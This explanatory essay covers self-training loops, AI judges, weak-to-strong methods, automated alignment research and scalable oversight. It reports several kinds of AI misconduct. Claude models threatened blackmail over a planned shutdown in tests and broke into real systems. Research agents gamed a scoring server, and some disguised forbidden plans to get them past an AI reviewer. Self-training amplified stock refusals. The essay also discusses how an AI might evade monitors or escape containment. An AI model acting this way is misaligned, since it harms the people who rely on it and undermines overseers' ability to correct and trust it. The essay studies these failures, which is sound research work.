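A model can gain from grading itself if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Suppose it answers a kind of question correctly 40% of the time. If it writes four answers and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Choosing among the four at random would leave its accuracy at 40%, but a perfect judge would raise it to about 87%. The model could then learn to give the chosen answers on its first try.

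There is some reason to expect a model to be a useful judge of its own answers, since it writes them one word at a time but can judge them once they are finished. Chen and colleagues' survey describes evidence that a language model's internal activity tracks whether its current attempt is going well, even before it writes any criticism. But the research on subtly incorrect programs showed that models sometimes can't explain what is wrong with work they could have done correctly themselves.

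The model that writes or judges the training data can also be given information that the finished model won't have. In *Step-On-Feet Tuning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave a small Llama model 16 principles and a few human-written examples to use when answering questions. They trained it to give the same answers without that material, then repeated the process with the improved model. This resembles iterated amplification, except that the model gets help from a page of instructions instead of from the assistants.

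At first, training made the model refuse too often. Two of the five examples were refusals that began with a disclaimer about being an AI language model. After one round of training, 37.5% of the model's answers had this form, and after three rounds 60.4% did. The refusals were the easiest examples to imitate, and each new model learned from a previous model that already overused them.

The researchers then wrote 48 more varied examples, only five of them refusals, and showed the model four at random each time. The share of stock disclaimers after three rounds fell to 23.4%. With these examples, several rounds gave better results than one, including on a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Much of the new information in this loop came from the people who wrote the examples, and the loop exaggerated whatever was easiest to learn from the examples.

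### When nothing new enters

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop that is entirely self-contained. The model's reward for an answer is

reward = log P(answer | question)

where P is the probability that the model itself gives the answer. The model therefore learns to prefer whatever it already finds plausible. This sounds useless, but the paper cites experiments from 2025 in which such rewards worked better than trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

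A small calculation shows how that can happen. If training penalizes drifting from the previous round's model, with a weight of 1, each round squares the odds between any two answers. An answer that starts with a 60% chance against a single rival goes to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Suppose the right answer starts at 60% on seven questions out of ten and at 40% on the other three. The model's accuracy rises from 54% to about 69% after three rounds. It cannot exceed 70%, the share of questions on which the model favoured the right answer from the start.

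This is the same gain the chess models got from a lower sampling temperature. The model stops making occasional mistakes but makes its usual ones almost every time. On the three questions it gets wrong, the chance of the right answer falls from 40% to 4%, so a better judge added later would rarely have a right answer to choose.

Chen and colleagues report several real cases of this. Tan and colleagues found that rewards tied to a model's confidence give too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforces the model's most confident errors. Systems that answer questions about pictures can earn a reward for consistent answers while ignoring the picture. In a study of literary translation, models that revised their own drafts improved the style much more than the accuracy, and moved the text towards their own way of writing.

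Accurate grading doesn't guarantee success either. In a study by Lin, a model learned to write code that had to pass real tests. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero, and the usual penalties for drift didn't prevent the collapse.

### The best recent results

Since 2024, self-training has worked best where a program can check the answers. In the systems Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a language model both invents problems and solves them. In R-Zero, one copy of the model learns to pose problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and both improve without human-written problems. Chen and colleagues found that such methods work very well in areas like formal mathematics, where a program can verify the answers.

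*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems published between 2022 and August 2026. Of these, 31 improved against a target that a machine could check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. The other 14 relied on more open-ended results. Self-Verified Distillation has improved models without any outside check. The model starts with only a list of questions, answers them, filters its answers and trains on the ones it keeps. This has worked in maths, science and coding, where questions have definite answers and a model's most settled answer is often right.

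It is still unclear how far such gains can build on one another. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) cites a review that found limited evidence of lasting, compounding improvement. In a test of reusable written procedures for AI agents, those written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference.

The survey also covers a theoretical argument by Zenil that a loop will degenerate if the share of information coming from outside it shrinks towards zero. In practice, developers can always avoid a completely closed loop by adding some human data or outside checks. Chen and colleagues say that no one has worked out how much self-generated data a given amount of outside information can support.

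### How many human judgements an AI judge can save

When the question is what people want, the outside information has to come from people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, in an important case, a few human judgements are not enough to correct a large number of AI ones.

They considered how to measure the share of a model's answers that are good. People check a small random sample, and an AI judge checks as many answers as anyone likes. A standard method combines the two:

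estimate = judge's average over many answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the answers people checked

If the judge approves 80% of answers, but people approve 10 percentage points more than the judge on the sample they share, the estimate is 90%. The average estimate is correct however biased the judge is. How much human work the judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones:

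value of each human judgement ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where 1 means that the judge adds nothing. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method of combining the same data does better. They also proved that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge agrees with people no more often than the model gives good answers (and at least half the time). In that case, each human judgement is worth at most two. A thousand human checks and a million AI ones then give an estimate no more precise than 2,000 human checks would.

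This is roughly because people have to measure the judge's errors before they can correct for them. If the judge errs at least as often as the model, measuring the judge's errors takes about as much work as measuring the model's.

A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show how useful it is. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time and is worthless. A judge that catches every bad answer but rejects one good answer in nine also agrees with people 90% of the time, yet it makes each human judgement worth 1.8 judgements made without it.

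Without human checks, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and five others correctly, and model B answers those 80 and 15 others correctly. The judge marks each extra correct answer as a mistake, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. A value learner would therefore look worse the further it went beyond its supervisor, as it would when measured by PGR.

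In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, the possible saving nearly always stayed below a factor of two, and was often much smaller. The main exception was when leading models judged a far weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped slightly.

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the mistakes the model makes, each human judgement can be worth at most 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could make each one worth up to 20. The theorem is also about measuring a model, and a model may still learn something from a biased judge, but people would need many judgements of their own to find out whether it had. Dorner and colleagues add that the result also applies to human judges who are less accurate than the model, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers.

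### Whether the lessons carry over

Even a good judge can grade only the situations in the training data, so the method is useful only if what the model learns there affects how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Other tests gave the model a chance to sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

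The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, all written by Claude, and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 1% |
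| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also gave good reasons for the action worked better. To get them, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. They also tried selecting good answers with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, but this worked even worse than the plain examples, probably because that model was inaccurate in such situations.

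The advice examples are the most interesting for value learning. In these, a user might want to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and Claude helps the user think it through without facing a dilemma or taking any action itself. This set worked as well as the larger set of dilemmas, which had 28 times as much data.

Nearly all of its benefit depended on one step. After writing a piece of advice, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the advice to fit. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour fell only to 19%. As in the 2022 experiment, the model produced better training data for itself when it had a human-written text to check its work against.

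The researchers also ran a broader automated audit to see whether the training had improved Claude's behaviour in general. The model trained on advice did best. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not on the audit, which is dangerous because it hides the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received that kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it.

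In another experiment, researchers trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. Few of them resembled the tests, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way, and Claude Opus 4.5, answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think?" The models may have learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves.

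These results show that values can spread from one kind of situation to a very different one. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

Later events gave more reason for caution. By May 2026, Anthropic had used these methods on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. That summer, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but they were still supposed to act on their values. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

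In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because teaching reasons may carry over much better than teaching actions but still not far enough.

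Improvements in a model's stated reasons may also become weaker evidence that its values have improved. The reasons in the training examples were explanations written for users, and a judge that reads only those explanations can't tell whether they reflect why the model acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

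## AI agents that research better alignment methods

People devised all the training methods described so far, even those in which a model writes and grades its own examples. If AI systems could devise better methods, each model could help improve how its successor learns. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave AI agents two research problems of this kind, and the agents did better than experienced people on both.

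### Five days of research

One problem was how to improve weak-to-strong training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) described an experiment with a student model of 4 billion parameters and a teacher model of 0.5 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Students in OpenAI's earlier experiments had gained least on this kind of task.

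The researchers had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train the student. Each agent could write code, run experiments and read the others' findings on a shared forum. Each agent couldn't see the correct answers, but it could send its student's predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR, the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

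Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight given to different examples. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though their PGR was still almost triple the researchers'. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Those that could organise their own work ran small tests of an idea before starting a full experiment.

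### How one of the new methods works

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong:

1. Before it trains on any labels, the student compares each pair of answers several times, with different wording and with the answers in both orders.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of pairs. Its clues are the teacher's confidence, the student's average opinion, how much that opinion changes with the wording, and whether student and teacher agree. It needs no correct answers, because it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
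3. Bayes' rule combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label into a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. The student trains on these probabilities.
5. The trained student's predictions replace its original opinions, and the method recalculates the teacher's error rates and the probabilities. It goes through this loop twice.

Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better (odds of 4 to 1), but the teacher chooses B. On pairs where the teacher is unreliable, it might choose B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The teacher's label divides the odds for A by 60/40 = 1.5, which leaves A with a 73% chance. On pairs where the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same label divides the odds by 9, and A's chance falls to 31%.

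As in other weak-to-strong training, the extra accuracy comes from the student's pre-training, and the method can't correct a misconception that the student and teacher share.

Another of the agents' methods was much simpler. The student trains first on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, and then, in smaller steps, on all of them. This reached a PGR of 0.68.

### Where the methods stopped working

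The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, in which the student had to judge whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in programming, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The other method reached 0.75 in maths but made the student worse at judging programs. That method relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

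The researchers also tried the statistical method described above on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and judgements of which answers were more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suspect a better way of asking would have revealed more.

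Some agents tried to raise their scores without improving the training. They found accidental patterns in the data that predicted the right answers without the teacher, took advantage of lucky runs, or worked out correct answers from the scoring server's replies. The researchers disqualified these entries. However, the researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Tricks based on accidental patterns also worked on test questions from a different source or level of difficulty, so a good score on those questions didn't prove that a method was sound. This is another case of overoptimisation, in which the agents optimised a measure of research success instead of a reward model.

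### Ten kinds of bad behaviour

The other problem was closer to teaching values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. After other agents surveyed the existing research, each team member proposed a method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. The rules forbade training on a stronger model's answers, so the agents couldn't simply teach the small model to imitate Claude.

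For each test of bad behaviour, the researchers calculated the share of the gap that a method closed. This works like PGR, except that the gap runs from the model's original score to a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean of these shares across the three to five tests for each failure. With two tests, a method that closes 90% of one gap and 40% of the other gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%. If it closes none of the second gap, it gets zero, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring a test.

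The first version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when someone pressures it | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
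| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
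| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The winning method for reducing deception used knowledge the model already had. A small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly, but go along with "Sydney" if a user offers a tip or asks it to continue a document that contains the mistake. The agent trained the model to give the same answer in these cases as it would without the pressure. The agent also wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, which discouraged it from contradicting everything.

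For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then audited the models' behaviour with Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the worst thing the model does. The trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure. However, Claude models did the research, ran the audit and scored it, so a blind spot shared by Claude models could have affected all three.

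The training also made the models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

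The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while a team of agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The researchers therefore see the result mainly as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. Most of the agents' proposals were variations on published work, and 98% of those for sycophancy used the same known technique.

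A Claude monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the AI reviewer by disguising it. None of these attempts became a reported result.

### A weaker model improves a stronger one

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment training, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after its full training, closed 72%.

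This is close to what a chain of self-improving learners would need at every step, which is a model that can improve the values of a more capable successor. But Sonnet was searching for high scores on the same audit used to judge its success, so the audit wasn't an independent test. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

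### A score made from existing answers

In both experiments, the agents had a score to improve because people already knew what a good result looked like. The agents found better ways to train models, but people had already decided what the models should learn. In the April experiment, PGR was based on how well the student's predictions matched preferences that people had recorded, including any they would regret. In the August experiment, the tests came with answer keys or grading rules.

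Anthropic expects the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from having ideas to evaluating them. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments towards a given goal from working out what the goal should be and how to measure it, and notes that designing the measures is often the hardest part. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from October 2026, found that people are still pivotal when agents create new tests for AI systems, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents weren't good enough at pinpointing where someone had gamed a score.

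Wen and colleagues think that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would allow progress on problems that have no such score. Anthropic gives the example of planning research projects, where people can judge the plans only roughly. If agents found a training method that worked across many subjects, developers could apply it to those rough judgements to train a model that judges plans better than people do. Agents could then use that model's ratings as the missing score. In principle, the same approach could work for questions of value, with people's hasty judgements as the weak labels.

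Nobody would know whether the method still worked on questions without known answers. In April, one of the agents' best methods looked excellent until it failed on programs, and the researchers could detect that failure only because they had the correct answers. On a question without known answers, the same failure would look like an ordinary disagreement between student and teacher. Success on many different scored problems would make such a failure less likely, but the problems people can score may differ from the rest in ways that affect whether the method works.

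### Whether people can trust the agents' research

If agents do most of the research on aligning their successors, people have to rely on systems whose own alignment is uncertain. An agent with bad aims could sabotage the work and persuade people to approve an unsafe successor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating this research could fail even if the agents have no hidden aims.

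Before releasing a new model, people need an overall estimate of whether it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that this estimate involves judgements people tend to get wrong, such as how much a test of honesty reveals about a model's behaviour when the stakes are real. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

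Combining the results of many studies is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion about a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model has a one in ten billion chance of passing all ten. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and a dangerous model would pass every study if it were false. The chance of passing all ten is then about 5%. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling don't solve this problem, because neither has a good way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

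Science usually corrects its mistakes eventually. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an ether, and later experiments helped change their minds. But people might release a dangerous AI system before anyone found the error. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, which can be tested against measures such as revenue and can usually recover from failure.

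Jan Leike, who worked on the April study and on recursive reward modelling, replies in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. He argues that they only need to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They can check its work because this is their own field. If people are capable of aligning a superintelligence, then so is a system with the same ability. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that such systems would at first face a problem much like ours, and describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers work at ten times human speed.

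The April experiment gives this reply some support. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with those ideas themselves. In August, however, the agents produced too many methods for people to inspect by re-running them, and the monitor that looked for cheating was the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

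Leike also suggests having agents replicate their most interesting results many times. This would expose results that were due to chance, but copies of one model may repeat the same error of judgement. A reader of his post pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. The reader added that judgement enters every stage of research, even the choice of which results to plot, so people can't check it separately.

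Leike's case is strongest for the first such agents, whose work people can still follow. He admits that his team made little progress during 2025 on difficult tasks without clear measures of success, which include automated alignment research. Part of his optimism came from audits showing that models had become much better behaved, and he wrote before the security incidents of summer 2026. For models far beyond human ability, he compares the work to optimising a test that people can't look at and don't fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" at that stage.

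Researchers can test parts of this dispute now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in research papers while another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people have solved too recently for the solutions to be in the agents' training data. Experiments like these could show how often reviewers miss an error, at least when somebody else knows where it is.

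## How errors grow or shrink from one round to the next

When reviewers miss an error, the next learner trains on it and may then help judge the learner after that. All the proposals described so far therefore depend on each round removing more error than it adds.

A simple model makes this concrete. Let a learner's error be the share of its judgements that are wrong, and suppose that

next error = r × present error + b

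where r is how much of the present error carries over into the next round, and b is the new error that every round adds. In real loops r and b would change over time, so this is only an illustration. If the error starts at 10% and b is 2%, the outcome depends on r:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 7% | 14% |
| After two | 5.5% | 19% |
| After three | 4.8% | 25% |
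| In the long run | 4% | Keeps growing |

If r is below 1, the error settles at b / (1 − r), which here is 2% / 0.5 = 4%. If a learner started with an error of 3%, its error would rise toward 4%. If r is above 1, old mistakes produce new ones faster than each round corrects them. This could happen if a learner picks up a false rule from a few bad labels and applies it to cases that its teacher had judged correctly.

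Filtering out doubtful labels, giving the supervisor longer to think and checking answers against the world should all lower r. Distillation and situations that no supervisor has judged before add to b.

Several earlier experiments fit this pattern. Filtering helped the chain of chess-puzzle teachers, and restarting from the original model kept agents trained against a simulated judge from carrying over earlier mistakes. The small Llama model that overused stock refusals behaved as if r were above 1 for that fault. A round can also add error even when the judge is always right. In the coding study that Chen and colleagues report, the model's success rate collapsed even though real tests determined its reward.

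### Fixing some answers and breaking others

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this formula on language models that reconsider their own answers. It used two probabilities: the chance C that a model keeps a right answer and the chance S that it corrects a wrong one. In the simple model, r = C − S and b = 1 − C. If a model keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones, then r is 0.75, b is 5%, and the error settles at 20%.

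Yang and colleagues measured C and S in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for eight models on eight sets of tasks. As the formula implies, the final accuracy didn't depend on the starting accuracy. When a perfect checker stopped the model from changing right answers, b fell to zero and accuracy approached 100%.

Small changes can determine whether revision fixes more answers than it breaks. In *Beyond Self-Consistency*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model solve competition maths problems and then revise each solution ten times. Its accuracy started at 53.8%, and how that changed depended on what information the model was given for each revision.

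| What the model saw | Wrong answers fixed per revision | Right answers broken per revision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full previous solution | 3.8% | 2.0% | 63.6% |
| The same, with instructions to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.4% |
| Only its previous answer | 7.0% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 50.6% |

The model corrected the most mistakes when it saw a solution to a different problem, but it also changed so many right answers to wrong ones that it ended up less accurate than it started. When it saw its full previous solution, it would correct as many answers as it spoiled at an accuracy of about 65%.

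Wu and colleagues also trained the model on its own revisions without giving it the correct answers. On six problems where its most common answer had been wrong, average accuracy rose from 5.7% to 12.8%, and the most common answer became correct on two of them. Four of the five other methods they tested lowered accuracy on these problems. So a model can sometimes correct itself even when its most common answer is wrong, at least in maths, where reworking a solution can expose a faulty step. Many value judgements don't have steps that a model can check in this way.

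### Settling on the checker's opinion

A training loop can reduce error round after round and still converge on a wrong answer. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model that generates data, has a verifier reject implausible examples, and retrains on the rest. For a simple statistical model, they proved that with enough data the learner's estimate converges to the verifier's own belief. The verifier's yes-or-no decisions gradually pass on this belief, even if it is never stated.

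Suppose a learner is estimating how much residents mind noise at night. The true answer is 10 on some scale, the verifier believes it is 11, and the learner starts at 8. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's belief, the estimates go 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.6, 10.8 and so on towards 11. The learner's error falls from 2 to 0.25 in the first two rounds and then rises towards 1, so anyone who watched only those two rounds would think the process was working very well.

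The researchers saw similar early gains when they trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, they retrained the model on the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. The model reached 21.2 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Its images deteriorated badly without a verifier, and the gains stopped early or reversed with weak verifiers.

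Even a weak verifier can help. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked examples did worse than the model that had generated them. It did better than the generator when a verifier selected the examples, even if the verifier scored only about 0.6 on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and perfect checking scores 1.

*Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (2026) explains why later rounds can undo earlier gains. As the error shrinks, each round can remove less error, but bad examples that get past the filter keep adding noise.

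Forgetting can also stop progress, even if a program checks every answer perfectly. Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, studied theorem-proving systems that invent their own practice problems. In Jiang's mathematical model, the problems lie on a branching map with L steps between forks. The number of problems within reach doubles at each fork, but the system may forget a share ε of what it is practising at each step. Its knowledge is sure to keep growing only if

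2 × (1 − ε)^L > 1

With ten steps between forks, the system can tolerate an ε of up to 6.7% if it remembers which problem each new one came from, so that it can keep moving outward. If it instead picks neighbouring problems at random, it can stall once ε passes about 0.17%. Jiang notes that R-Zero, one of the self-play systems mentioned earlier, got worse after several rounds.

### When each overseer trains a stronger one

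The errors described so far have been accidents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) considers students that try to get past their overseers. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger system becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of success is

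p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower succeeds about one time in 11. The whole chain works only if every step does, so

chance of overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each system has a rating for general ability and separate ratings for overseeing others and evading oversight. The slope for each of these two skills is the number of points its rating rises for each extra point of general ability. In one of the researchers' examples, both slopes are 1. The final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability, and its evasion rating is 300 points above the first overseer's oversight rating. At equal general ability, an overseer would therefore have a 200-point advantage over its opponent.

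If we split the 500-point gap into n equal steps, each opponent is 500/n points above its overseer in general ability, and its lead in the contest between them is 500/n − 200 points.

| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 5 | −100 | 64% | 11% |
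| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but taking more of them creates more chances to fail. The overseer's advantage can't exceed 200 points however small the steps are, so its chance of success at each step can't exceed 76%. In this example, two steps are best.

The best number of steps depends on the contest. If both slopes are 1 and opponents have the advantage at equal general ability, a single step appears to be best. If overseers gain more from extra ability than opponents do, longer chains become worthwhile as the total distance grows.

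Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games against one another. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then calculated how often the best chain would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
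| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. Debate was promising in another way, since more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In the programming game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. All four estimates fall far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. The paper cites a US limit for nuclear reactors of less than one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

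### Hostile students, linked steps and repairs

These estimates assume that every student is trying to win. A student that only misunderstood its overseer should be easier to correct, and a corrigible one would help with the correction. But the students in these games were ordinary models that researchers had told to play a part. A model that training had made deceptive might be considerably harder to oversee.

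Multiplying the chances also assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may affect one another. If whatever makes oversight work at one step also makes it work at the next, the chain will do better than the formula predicts. In the two-step example, if both steps always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance of success would be 43% instead of 18%. Dependence has the opposite effect when several overseers check the same student, because the second overseer then catches fewer of the mistakes the first one missed.

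Finally, this model assumes that nobody repairs the system between rounds, so a single failure ruins the chain. If each step works 90% of the time, the chance that ten in a row work is about 35%. If people could repair a failed system half the time before the next round, the system would work about 83% of the time in the long run, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

People can repair a failure only if they notice it while it is still reversible. They are much less likely to succeed if the failed system is hostile and can interfere.

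### When judge and student make the same mistakes

A second AI system is an obvious way to catch the first one's mistakes, but it helps only to the extent that it makes different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

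Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' chances of accepting a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. In the worst case it is 5%, because the less accurate model catches none of the other's mistakes.

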